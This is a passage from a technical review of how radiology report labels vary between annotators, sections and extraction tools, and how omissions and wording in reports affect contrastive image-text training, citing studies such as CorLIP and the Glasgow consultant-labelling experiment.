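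Labels can depend as much on which section of the report is used as on whether the report or the image is labelled. Fytas and colleagues labelled the Findings and Impressions of 735 MIMIC-CXR studies separately, and average kappa between the two sections was only 0.31. Model rankings also changed with the reference standard. On the Cambridge data, the model that ranked first for atelectasis against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels.

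### What better label extraction can and can't fix

Some published labels are wrong even though the report is right. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a check of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. At least one of two experts disputed the label on 71 of them. The report matched the expert's opinion in 61 cases and the dataset's label in 8. Negation was a common cause, because labelling software can find the word "effusion" and miss the "no" in front of it. Better labelling software would fix most of these errors.

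Jain and colleagues tried to predict the image labels from the report. They trained an image classifier and ran it on the MIMIC-CXR radiographs. They then trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict the classifier's output from the Impression alone, and fitted a final step to the radiologists' image labels. VisualCheXbert's average F1 on the eight conditions was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the usual labeller. It also scored higher than the radiologist who had labelled the Impressions.

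About 60% of the total gain came from lung opacity and enlarged cardiomediastinum, the two labels that the instructions had distorted. F1 for effusion didn't improve. F1 for cardiomegaly rose by 0.16, presumably because the model had learned what sort of report tends to accompany an enlarged heart. That association is useful for estimating how common a condition is, but two patients with identical Impressions get identical labels even if only one has an enlarged heart.

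Ordinary label extraction has since become cheap and accurate. In *More performant and scalable*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) used three general-purpose language models to mark 18 conditions in 50,188 chest CT reports, at a cost of about three dollars. AUC was 96.2% for Deepseek, 96.0% for Doubao and 94.1% for Qwen. The reference standard was the dataset's official labels, which a smaller language model had extracted from the same reports, so the scores measure agreement between models about the text rather than how well the text matches the scans. The three models' labels also differed noticeably for atelectasis, lung opacity and medical material, which Li, Lai and colleagues attributed to vague definitions.

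Software can measure heart size, so a radiologist's judgement of it can be checked against something other than another opinion. In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues measured the width of the heart relative to the chest on 246,904 radiographs and counted a ratio above 0.55 as cardiomegaly. They also extracted cardiomegaly labels from the reports, using both the older CheXpert labeller and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

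| | CheXpert labeller | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio, labelled as cardiomegaly | 4.2% of radiographs | 7.4% |
| High ratio, not labelled as cardiomegaly | 13% | 10% |

The CheXpert labeller gave no cardiomegaly label to about three-quarters of the radiographs with a high ratio. Llama was clearly better, but it still missed well over half of them. The study's other percentages imply that Llama also labelled more hearts as enlarged when the ratio was normal, about 3.3% of all radiographs against 1.4% for CheXpert.

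A high ratio doesn't prove that a radiologist omitted something. The cut-off is a convention, the software can misplace the edge of the heart, and a radiologist may have good reason to think a heart looks larger than it is. A stronger language model might also find mentions that Llama missed. Even so, the comparison fits what the human readers found, and part of the gap probably comes from the reports themselves, so better extraction can't close it completely.

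Developers can at least avoid treating unmentioned findings as definitely absent. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, use a language model to turn each sentence of a CT report into a finding, a status (present, absent or uncertain) and a location. In training, a finding reported as absent counts as a full negative, an unmentioned one counts as a negative with 30% of that weight, and an uncertain one doesn't count. In testing on abdominal CT, their model's AUC was 92.3% when they skipped unmentioned findings and 88.9% when they counted them as negative. Other developers add omitted normal findings to the report text, which risks adding false ones.

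None of these rules helps when the report contradicts the image. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compares reports with expert labels for 58 knee MRI studies. The two agreed almost perfectly on the anterior cruciate ligament, with an AUC of 0.996. But 13 of the 35 knees in which the experts marked an effusion had reports stating that there was none. The radiologists and the experts may have disagreed about how much fluid counts as an effusion. Mixing an image model's predictions equally with the report labels raised average agreement with the experts across all findings from 0.892 to 0.927. Using the predictions only to fill gaps in the report labels didn't help. The set is small, but it suggests that mismatches between reports and images aren't confined to chest radiographs.

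### Six people read the same reports

The people who label reports also differ from one another. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023) gave 200 reports from Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, to six people with different backgrounds, who labelled them without seeing the images. They could choose from 63 labels for findings that were present and 62 for findings the report ruled out. Three board-certified radiologists labelled the same reports, and the reference standard included any label that at least two of them used.

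The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of labels that both the annotator and the reference used, TN the number neither used, FP the number only the annotator used, and FN the number only the reference used. The measure has the same scale as kappa.

| Annotator | Findings present | Findings absent | Seconds per report |
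|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | 0.77 | 0.92 | 98 |
| Radiologist, 2 years | 0.71 | 0.88 | 76 |
| Final-year medical student | 0.71 | 0.88 | 146 |
| Radiographer, 3 years | 0.65 | 0.88 | 135 |
| Physician outside radiology, 7 years | 0.64 | 0.77 | 99 |
| Radiographer, 15 years | 0.57 | 0.64 | 232 |

Everyone did better on findings that the report ruled out, probably because "no pneumothorax" leaves little room for interpretation. Among individual findings, the annotators and the reference matched most often on effusion, infiltrate, oedema and cardiomegaly. These were also among the most frequently used labels, so the counts don't show that they were the easiest. Pneumonia wasn't among the labels with the most agreement, although it is a common reason for ordering a chest radiograph. Radiologists often leave that diagnosis open because it also depends on symptoms and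 blood tests.

The annotators erred mostly by adding labels. After matching as many labels as possible, Li, Pehrson and colleagues had 760 unmatched labels from the annotators and only 131 from the reference. They suggest that less experienced people overinterpret the text or worry about missing something. But the voting rule must account for some of the difference, because it dropped any label that only one of the three senior radiologists used, while the comparison kept every label from each annotator. A fairer test would have scored each senior radiologist alone against the other two.

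The annotators also tended to choose broader labels than the reference. For example, "decreased translucency" covers almost anything that makes the lung look whiter. The less experienced radiographer used it for 29 findings, while nobody else used it more than 10 times. For infiltrates, though, the annotators sometimes picked a more specific type where the reference had the general label.

The medical student annotated better than the physician from another specialty, but there was only one of each, so the difference could be entirely personal. Li, Pehrson and colleagues offer another possible explanation: specialists may look for what matters in their own work and ignore the rest, while students are used to learning new tasks. The results for the two radiographers could also reflect individual differences. The radiologists' advantage is hard to interpret too, because radiologists set the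 reference standard. It may partly reflect better comprehension and partly a shared sense of which findings deserve a label.

Task-specific training can matter more than a medical specialty. *Development of image-based decision support systems* describes two research assistants in Bonn who labelled 18,000 intensive-care reports under the supervision of a radiology resident. On another 500 reports, their average kappa with the resident was 0.92 in one comparison and 0.91 in the other. This is much closer agreement than one would expect from untrained readers, but because the resident had supervised them, they may have learned the resident's habits as well as how to interpret the reports.

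### Experience within one specialty

An earlier experiment by the Copenhagen group comes closer to isolating the effect of experience, because all six annotators were radiologists. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2022), two novice, two intermediate and two experienced radiologists labelled 100 chest radiographs without clinical information. The novices each used "decreased translucency" for 31 to 51 images, while the experienced radiologists never used it. The experienced radiologists used "infectious infiltrate" for 13 to 30 images, compared with at most 2 for the novices.

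The difference is similar to one of descriptive granularity in reports, so novices might also write vaguer descriptions, though they weren't asked to write any. More specific labels weren't necessarily more reliable. When either of the experienced radiologists marked an infectious infiltrate, the other usually didn't. Their positive agreement, the share of their uses of the label that matched, was 0.14. One of them also marked atelectasis on 50 images, while the other five radiologists marked it on between 9 and 25. The experiment had no reference standard, so it can show that experience changes the labels but not that it improves them.

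Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, did have a reference. They asked five medical students, five junior radiologists and five senior ones to outline structures on 53 intensive-care radiographs. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap area of two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1.

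| Structure | Students | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Superior vena cava (a large vein near the heart) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Opacity from pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Experience made little difference for the heart but a great deal for the superior vena cava, whose edges are hard to see. For pneumonia, most of the improvement came between students and juniors, and seniors were only 0.01 better than juniors. The juniors' lung score was low partly because one of them didn't follow the instructions. The reader with by far the most years of experience was only average for most structures.

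The paper's text lists the superior vena cava and the lung as the structures where years of experience had a statistically significant effect, but its results table lists the superior vena cava and the heart. Experience explained about 14% of the variation for the superior vena cava, the only structure listed as significant in both.

Three senior radiologists drew the reference outlines together, which may give the senior group an advantage where the true edge is unclear. This matters little for lungs, because most of a lung's outline is easy to see. But a pneumonic opacity often fades gradually into normal lung, and seniors may place its edge where other seniors would. No CT scan or other outside evidence showed who was right.

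### Twenty-two radiologists and one severity score

Armato, Drukker and colleagues' *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (2025) had a larger annotator pool of 22 radiologists, half of them chest specialists. They graded the severity of Covid-19 on portable chest radiographs for a competition between AI systems. A radiologist scored each lung from 0 to 4 for how much of it was affected and from 1 to 3 for how dense the affected area looked. Software multiplied the two scores for each lung and added the results. If one lung scored 2 for extent and 3 for density and the other scored 1 for both, the total was 7 out of a possible 24.

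Multiplying the component scores makes small differences larger. If two radiologists agree that a lung is almost completely affected but choose neighbouring density scores, their results differ by 4 points. The entry test allowed such differences. Candidates scored ten cases and passed if fewer than 20% of their component scores were more than one step away from those of one experienced chest radiologist.

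Three radiologists graded each test image. Agreement between their scores, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.68 to 0.74. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point disagreement. These values can't be compared directly with the ordinary kappas for yes-or-no labels. The many images with no visible disease probably also raised the kappas, since the leading AI system's agreement with the reference fell from 0.885 to 0.851 when Armato and colleagues left them out.

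The 22 radiologists contributed unevenly. They volunteered and graded as many cases as they had time for, from 2 to 1,163, with a median of 170. The busiest contributed roughly a fifth of all readings. Each test image was given the median of three scores, which reduced the effect of any one radiologist's habits. The 2,079 training images had only one score each, so a radiologist's tendency to grade high passed directly to the systems trained on those images.

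Armato and colleagues don't compare the chest specialists with the other radiologists, so the challenge can't show whether specialty affected the scores. The entry test may also have hidden some of any effect, because it admitted people who scored like a chest specialist. The competing systems agreed with one another more closely (weighted kappa up to 0.97) than the radiologists did. Many of the systems were trained on the same scores, so their agreement may partly reflect the habits of the people who graded those training images.

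## Theory and its tests: how wording and omission change what a model learns

How often reports mention a finding depends on how common it is and on the habits of the people writing. If nobody ever reports a finding that isn't there, the chance of a mention is a simple product:

P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned | present)

The last term is the chance that this writer mentions the finding when it is present. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to captions of everyday photographs. People tended to leave out small objects and typical properties, such as a banana being yellow. The most neglected kind of object appeared in the captions only about half as often as in the images. A classifier trained directly on such captions learns to predict what people would mention rather than what the image shows. Misra and colleagues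 trained a network to estimate the two factors separately, and it got better at predicting both.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of patients have an enlarged heart, and that one group of radiologists mentions it 90% of the time and another group 40% of the time. Counting mentions would put the share of patients with an enlarged heart at 27% (0.30 × 0.90) from the first group's reports and 12% (0.30 × 0.40) from the second's. A missing mention also means different things in the two groups. Among patients whose reports don't mention an enlarged heart, 4% of the first group's have one (3 in 73), compared with 20% of the second group's (18 in 88).

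Now suppose the second group reads 80% of the radiographs from portable bedside machines and 20% of those from fixed machines, and the first group reads the rest. Reports would then mention an enlarged heart for 15% of portable images and 24% of fixed ones, although the true figure is 30% for both. A model can lower its loss by linking portable images with a normal heart. None of the experiments below tests this link, but it resembles the pattern that Jain and colleagues found in Stanford's reports, where radiologists seemed to mention atelectasis less often in patients with support devices.

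### What a missing mention means

Most findings that a report doesn't mention are absent, but the proportion varies by condition. In the sample that Kobayashi and colleagues checked, 20% of the studies with no mention of an effusion had one, compared with 7% for an enlarged heart. The figure was higher for effusions because they were so common in the sample, even though radiologists were much less likely to omit an effusion that was present than an enlarged heart.

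The text alone can't reveal how much of a low figure is due to omission. If 12% of reports mention an enlarged heart, the true prevalence could be 30% with many omissions, or 12% with none. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore rely on a known or estimated prevalence. They also assume that every image showing a given finding has the same chance c of a mention:

P(mentioned | image) = c × P(present | image)

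Under this assumption, a model that predicts mentions perfectly underestimates every probability by the same factor. It still ranks the images correctly, so its AUC is unaffected, but a fixed cut-off can fail badly. If c is 0.4, the model never gives an image more than a 40% chance of having the finding, so a cut-off of 50% would miss every case.

In the example with portable machines, c differs between the two kinds of image, so the ranking goes wrong too. A constant c also looks doubtful for cardiomegaly, where the reported and unreported cases differed. Kobayashi and colleagues loosen the assumption by letting c differ between subtypes, such as a small effusion on the left and a severe atelectasis on the right. This helps if radiologists omit mild cases more often, but not if the omissions depend on something outside the subtype, such as the machine or the ward.

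Kobayashi and colleagues use these assumptions to train a model that writes reports. From each report the model generates, they make one version that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. Ordinary training would favour the version without the finding whenever the radiologist hadn't mentioned it, so they subtract their estimate of how much of that preference comes from unreported findings. Their models detected more findings as a result, including some that the original reports had left out.

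### Findings that never appear in the text

In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse the extreme case in which every text omits the same attributes. They prove that, under idealised conditions, contrastive training produces an image representation that depends only on the attributes the texts describe consistently. Adding more image-text pairs of this kind doesn't change the result, because the new texts omit the same attributes. A model may still be able to predict an omitted attribute, but only through its correlation with attributes the texts describe.

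One test of the theory used simulated data with ten attributes. When the attributes were independent, the representation predicted the described attributes almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the attributes were correlated, some of the omitted ones became partly predictable. Another test, which paired photographs of simple objects with text from templates, gave similar results.

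The proof shows that attributes the text sometimes gets wrong also drop out of the representation. This seems relevant to inconsistent descriptions, but the experiments altered attributes too often to show how much ordinary inconsistency matters. Cai and colleagues altered each affected attribute with a probability of 75% in the simulation and 90% in the experiment with photographs. The proof is also limited to a simplified version of the contrastive loss, not the one developers use.

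In this theory, omission can sometimes help. If an attribute varies between hospitals for reasons unrelated to disease, a model may transfer better when the descriptions omit it. In the simulation, well-chosen omissions improved classification when the distribution of some attributes changed. A developer might therefore want to leave out some details, but radiologists don't choose their omissions for that purpose.

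Durugöl and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real chest CT reports. They deleted every mention of the 18 findings in their main test, including synonyms and subtypes, and retrained their model. AUC fell from 87.7% to 77.9% on scans from the same source and from 82.8% to 73.4% on scans from another hospital. The deletions removed about a third of all statements that something was present. When the researchers removed a similar share at random instead, AUC fell by at most 0.2 points.

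A model can apparently tolerate many missing mentions as long as every finding is still mentioned sometimes, but it does much worse when a finding is never mentioned. Real omissions fall between these two extremes, and neither deletion experiment reproduced how radiologists omit findings more often in some patients than in others.

The drop also varied widely by finding. AUC for consolidation fell from 92.7% to 73.8%, while AUC for pleural effusion fell only from 98.1% to 96.6%. Cai and colleagues' theory would attribute the smaller drop to closely related terms, such as "fluid collection", that had stayed in the training text. The test labels also came from reports, so these scores can't measure how well the model detects findings that radiologists overlooked or chose not to mention.

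### When training on reports helps

If a model learns mainly what reports describe, training on reports should help most with tasks that depend on those things. Bergström, Yue and Johansson (2025), in *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?*, tested this by comparing seven pretrained models. RAD-DINO, Medical MAE and C2L learned from images alone. BioViL-T, GLoRIA and BiomedCLIP learned to align images with reports or captions. MRM learned to fill in hidden words in reports and hidden patches in images.

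Bergström and colleagues kept each pretrained image network fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it for five tasks. The diagnostic task was to choose between five conditions, with labels extracted from the reports. Another was to place the patient in one of five age bands. The three prognostic tasks were to predict discharge within 3 days, pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) within 12 months, and readmission within 12 months.

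They also trained a classifier on the report text alone to see how much the reports revealed about each answer. The table gives the results with roughly 1,700 to 3,200 training examples.

| Task | AUC from text alone | AUC of the best image model | Best image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 98.5% | 84.2% | MRM |
| Age | 80.6% | 94.8% | Medical MAE |
| Discharge within 3 days | 76.0% | 79.4% | MRM |
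| Pulmonary hypertension within 12 months | 76.6% | 75.2% | RAD-DINO |
| Readmission within 12 months | 60.7% | 61.3% | RAD-DINO |

The text did so well on diagnosis because the labels came from it. GLoRIA and BioViL-T also compared well with the other models on diagnosis when there were few labelled images, but RAD-DINO overtook both when there were more than about 1,000 labelled images. On age, which radiologists rarely discuss, GLoRIA and BioViL-T fell behind the best models, which were Medical MAE, MRM and RAD-DINO. Even C2L, which had done poorly on diagnosis, beat BioViL-T and came close to GLoRIA.

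In the prognostic tasks, GLoRIA, BioViL-T and MRM predicted discharge well from few examples, possibly because discharge depends on conditions that the reports describe. But BioViL-T was the worst model for pulmonary hypertension at every sample size, and the results for readmission were similar.

The seven models also differ in design, image size and training data, so the gaps between them can't all be due to the use of reports. The change in ranking between diagnosis and age is more convincing, because the same models worked on radiographs from the same hospital and only the question changed. It suggests that aligning images with reports can discard visible information that the reports omit. MRM did well on most tasks despite learning from reports. Bergström and colleagues attribute this to its also having to reconstruct the image, which preserves details that the text leaves out.

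They also used reports at a later stage, training a teacher model on both images and reports and then training an image-only model to imitate its predictions. This improved readmission prediction when there were few examples, sometimes by more than changing the pretrained model did. For diagnosis, it helped no more than imitating a teacher trained only on images. For age, the teacher that used reports did worse than a model that used images alone. None of these experiments compares radiologists who omit more with those who omit less, so they test the general effect of what reports contain, not the two-group example.

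### Several reports can fit one image

Even complete and accurate reports would cause a problem in contrastive training. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained standard models on 60,000 frontal radiographs and their reports from MIMIC-CXR. With 128 pairs in each batch, AUC rose, peaked and then fell, even though the training loss kept improving. With 1,024 pairs, the models barely learned and AUC stayed near chance. A classifier trained on labels with the same image network didn't get worse late in training, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

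Gao and colleagues trace both failures to the loss, which counts every text in the batch except the image's own as wrong, even if it fits the image. In real batches of 128, they found that "no lung opacity" fitted about 85 of the 127 images it hadn't come with. "Lung opacity" fitted about 14 others, and even the rare "fracture" fitted 2.

Suppose a batch contains B texts, and m of them, including the image's own, make only claims that are true of a particular image. A model that uses only clinical content cannot identify which of these m texts is the image's own, so the best it can do is give each a probability of 1/m. The standard target is 1 for the image's own text and 0 for the others.

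During training, the push on each text's similarity score is the target e minus the model's current probability p. If q is 1/m for each of the m true texts and 0 for the rest, the push can be split in two:

e − p = (q − p) + (e − q)

Gao and colleagues call q − p the semantic part. It raises the scores of true texts, lowers those of false ones, and shrinks to zero as the model learns to tell them apart. They call e − q the identity part, which does not change as the model learns. If m is 4, the identity part is +0.75 for the image's own text, −0.25 for each of the other three true texts and 0 for the false ones. It therefore only raises the image's own text above others that fit the image equally well, and does not help separate true texts from false ones.

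A model that uses only clinical content can't give the image's own text a probability above 1/m, so its loss can't fall below −log(1/m) = log m.

At the start of training, the model gives every text a probability of about 1/B. Gao and colleagues compare the sizes of the two parts at this point by adding up the squares of their values over the batch. The semantic part comes to (B − m)/(mB) and the identity part to 1 − 1/m, so the identity part is larger by a factor of:

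B(m − 1) / (B − m)

The semantic share of the total is 1 / (1 + this ratio). The table gives this share for two cases in which a quarter of the texts are true of the image.

| B | m | Loss at the start (log B) | Floor (log m) | Identity part ÷ semantic part | Semantic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | 4.85 | 3.47 | 41 | 2.4% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 6.93 | 5.55 | 340 | 0.3% |

Clinical content can lower the loss by the same 1.39 in both cases, but the larger batch gives the model a much weaker signal to learn that content. This is consistent with the failure at a batch size of 1,024. The shares don't predict the exact batch size at which training fails, however, because they describe the gradient on the similarity scores before it passes back through the networks. Models still learn something with batches of 128, even though the semantic share may be only a few per cent.

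### How wording and sentence order become cues

Once the loss reaches log m, the semantic part is zero, and the model can lower the loss further only by distinguishing the image's own text from the other true texts. With m = 32, a small increase in the score of the image's own text lowers the loss by about 0.97 times that increase. If the target were q, the same change would not lower the loss.

The distinguishing features could be word choice or sentence order in the text, and a marker at the edge, a medical device or printed text in the image. Suppose one radiologist writes "cardiomegaly" and starts with the heart, while another writes "the heart is enlarged" and starts with the lungs. If their departments also use different side markers, a model can match each style to its marker. It then learns to separate two phrases that mean the same thing, and uses part of its capacity to recognise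 markers instead of hearts.

These cues don't help the model answer later questions about "cardiomegaly" in images from elsewhere. This would explain why AUC falls while the training loss improves. Differences between annotators would also do more damage than random variation, because the model can more easily match consistent personal habits to an image.

Gao and colleagues found evidence of this on the image side. They had a model locate an enlarged heart and counted the answer correct if the strongest response lay inside a box approved by a radiologist. Accuracy fell from 0.394 when the model's AUC peaked to 0.213 at the end of training. In their example images, the response moved away from the heart and towards markers and devices. They didn't isolate the effect of wording or sentence order in the same way, so that part of the explanation rests more on the theory.

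### The same failures with cubes and spheres

Radiographs differ from other images in many ways, any of which might have caused the failures. To rule out most of them, Gao and colleagues built an artificial dataset called CLEVR-Radiology. Each of its 60,000 images shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder. Each object has a colour, a size and a material, making twelve attributes in total, and each attribute has one normal value. Six of the attributes are abnormal 20% of the time, and the other six are abnormal 3% of the time.

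A program writes the reports from templates. It always mentions an abnormal attribute but includes only some of the normal ones, as a radiologist might. It might write "The sphere is unremarkable" or "Both cubes demonstrate small size". The researchers know exactly which statements are true of which images, so neither medical language nor annotator error can affect the result.

Both failures appeared again. AUC rose and then fell with a moderate batch size, and training failed with batches of 4,096. Gao and colleagues had calculated the loss floor from the program's settings before training any models, and AUC peaked when the loss was close to that floor, as the theory predicts. This match is stronger evidence than the radiographs alone could give, because the number of true texts per image is known.

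Writing the reports from templates didn't prevent the failures, so standardising wording alone is not enough. The templates still allowed plenty of variety, with six ways to mention an abnormal attribute and a random selection of normal ones. Almost 95% of the reports were unique, although the scenes had only 707 different patterns of abnormality.

A stricter standard might do better. If every writer used exactly the same sentence for a given fact, the text network couldn't distinguish two copies of it. But full reports would still differ in which facts they included, and Gao and colleagues didn't test such a standard.

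### Changing the target instead of the text

CorLIP, a method from Gao and colleagues, changes which texts count as correct for an image instead of rewriting the training text. Software first converts each report into a list of findings that are present or absent. During training, a sentence counts as correct for every image whose list agrees with it. Longer texts get partial credit. If four of a report's five statements are true of an image, the report scores 0.8 before the scores are scaled to add up to 1.

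They tried a coarse list of 13 findings, extracted by the labeller CheXbert, and a finer list of 30, extracted by the language model MedGemma. The finer list distinguishes left from right for many findings. Each cell in the table gives the peak AUC on MIMIC-CXR, then the AUC at the end of training. All results are for batches of 128.

| Training text | Standard target | Corrected, 13 findings | Corrected, 30 findings |
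|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and Impression | 66.1%, 60.1% | 77.3%, 75.4% | 74.1%, 73.9% |
| Impression only | 68.1%, 61.1% | 79.0%, 72.5% | 70.8%, 63.4% |
| One sentence at a time | 68.2%, 66.5% | 81.6%, 81.4% | 75.8%, 75.8% |

With single sentences, the correction raised AUC and almost eliminated the late decline. It worked less well for Impressions, which still lost about 7 points after the peak. An Impression combines several findings and leaves out others, so one score for the whole text is a poor summary of what is true. The peak scores are somewhat inflated for every method because Gao and colleagues picked them using the test results, but the final scores are not.

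More data alone didn't solve the problem. Doubling the training set to 120,000 pairs raised the best standard result only from 68.2% to 70.6%. With the corrected target, the coarse list and single sentences, the same increase raised the best result from 81.6% to 86.5%. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' warning that more pairs can't make up for a fault that all of them share, although the fault here is in the target, not the text.

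The correction also made large batches usable, but only for models trained on single sentences. Those runs used the finer list, and their peak AUC rose from 71.1% with batches of 16 to 77.0% with batches of 512, and was still 75.7% at 2,048. Models trained on Impressions or full reports failed at 1,024 even with the corrected target.

Other methods besides CorLIP also deal with true texts that count as wrong. *SCCL-DT* (2026) proposes one and describes several earlier ones that adjust the target using medical knowledge or the similarity between reports. Gao and colleagues retrained some of the earlier methods under the same conditions. On MIMIC-CXR, MedCLIP peaked at 77.4% and a method by Ko and Park reached 78.9%. Both beat the version of CorLIP that uses the finer list, which means other approaches can produce much of the improvement on that test. CorLIP did better than both on data from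 other hospitals.

The improvement carried over to CT. Gao and colleagues trained models on 25,528 scans from the Merlin collection and tested them on 30 findings. Peak AUC was 67.9% with full reports, 75.8% with single sentences and 79.3% when the target was also corrected. Splitting up the reports accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Memory limits kept the batches to 18 scans, so this experiment couldn't test whether large batches also fail on CT.

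Durugöl and colleagues also found that the unit of text strongly affects performance. They kept the image and text networks fixed and trained only a small connecting layer, so they could change one thing at a time. With one overall representation per chest CT scan, AUC was 61.5% for whole reports, 80.7% for sentences and 85.2% for individual findings marked as present or absent.

The present-or-absent mark was important because text networks handle negation poorly. The network that Durugöl and colleagues used represented "effusion" and "no effusion" as more alike than two different findings usually were. When they trained their best model on the names of findings alone, AUC for pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) fell from 94.8% to 73.6%. Radiologists often rule out this condition, so without the marks, most mentions of it became false examples. Reversing a random fifth of the marks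 did much less harm, lowering average AUC by only 1.2 points.

### Coarse and fine lists of findings

CorLIP's results depend on which differences between reports the list of findings preserves. Suppose a batch has 12 patients with an effusion only on the left and 12 with one only on the right. If the list doesn't record the side, the sentence "left pleural effusion" counts as true of all 24. This removes more of the identity part, but it also rewards the model for matching the sentence to 12 images with an effusion on the wrong side. If the list separates left from right, the sentence counts as true of only 12 images, and training still rewards the model for learning the difference.

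Too much detail brings the original problem back. If the list also records each effusion's size and exact position, the sentence may fit only one image in the batch. The target is then the same as in standard training, which does not reward the model for recognising that two slightly different effusions are related. Gao and colleagues' results for single sentences suggest that the better choice depends on the test.

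| Test | Standard target | Corrected, 13 findings | Corrected, 30 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, peak AUC | 68.2% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| CheXpert, AUC | 82.1% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| VinDr (28 labels), AUC | 83.1% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Locating findings, accuracy | 30.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The coarse list did better on MIMIC-CXR, where the test labels use almost the same categories. The finer list did better on the other three tests, especially on VinDr, which has more labels, and on locating findings, where left and right matter. But the two lists also came from different software, so the level of detail may not explain the whole difference.

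Neither list solves omission, because CorLIP relies on the report for what an image shows. CorLIP also doesn't correct for findings that aren't on the list, and a sentence with only such findings still counts as correct for just one image. Gao and colleagues suggest arranging findings in a hierarchy, so that left and right effusions could share some training as effusions while remaining distinct, but they haven't tested this.

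## Experiments that train models on different annotators' labels

Researchers can measure how much an annotator affects a model by having several people independently label the same cases, then training one model on each person's labels. Nobody seems to have done this with full radiology reports. The existing experiments use severity grades, marked lesions or outlines, so they can show whether a model learns an annotator's habits of judgement, but not how an annotator's habits of wording affect it.

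### Eleven consultants and sixty records

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. The data were numerical, not images. Each of the 60 records gave a patient's values for six variables at one point in time: two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants graded every record from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades.

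Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.383 on the Glasgow data. This figure appears only in the abstract, which doesn't make clear whether it measures agreement among the consultants' grades or among their models' predictions.

Sylolypavan and colleagues next ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. Fleiss' kappa for the same predictions was 0.236, which is a fairer comparison with 0.383.

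The models reproduced some of the consultants' grading tendencies. One consultant graded 2 of the 60 records C and 6 E, while another graded 22 C and only 1 E. On the Bern data, the first consultant's model graded 1.4% of records C and 11.2% E, while the second consultant's model graded 12.5% C and 1.5% E. Both sets of grades were easy for a model to learn, but kappa between the two models was only 0.27.

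However, some of the disagreement between the models probably doesn't come from the consultants. Each model was trained on only 60 examples, so two models trained on different records graded by the same consultant would also disagree. Sylolypavan and colleagues didn't measure this or have the consultants grade any records twice.

The models agreed less about patients who were discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about patients who died (0.267). The gap was wider in a second test, which combined predictions from the last five hours and scored them more leniently (0.294 and 0.579). Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that clinicians agree more when predicting death than when deciding on discharge. That is plausible, but the consultants only graded severity, and the researchers counted an A as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death. The consultants also used E so rarely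 that the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results for patients who died.

### Why the majority vote did badly

A common way to handle disagreement is to train on the majority vote. When Sylolypavan and colleagues did this with all 11 consultants, the model's F1 on the Bern data was only 0.254. They then measured how "learnable" each consultant's grades were by repeatedly training a model on four-fifths of the grades and testing it on the rest. F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on a vote among only the consultants above 0.7 scored 0.438 in Bern, better than almost all the individual consultants' models.

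They attribute a consultant's low learnability score to rules that the consultant applies inconsistently or that are too complex for a model to recover from so few records. If several such consultants vote, the majority grades may not follow any rule that a model can learn.

The scoring may also explain part of the result. Every Bern record had A or E as its correct answer, so a B, C or D was always wrong. The type of F1 used here therefore equals the share of correct answers, and a model that always answered A would have scored 0.5, more than either consensus model. A vote among people who avoid the extreme grades will produce few As and Es, and a model trained on it will lose marks for choosing middle grades. In the more lenient version of the second test, middle grades could count towards discharge, and the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one.

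Grades that a model can learn easily aren't necessarily good ones. If a consultant graded every record C, a model could learn the grades perfectly, but they would be useless. Across the 11 consultants, the correlation between learnability and performance in Bern was 0.51 in the first test but −0.51 in the lenient one. Checking learnability before taking a vote takes little effort and may expose careless labelling, but 60 records are too few to show that it works in general.

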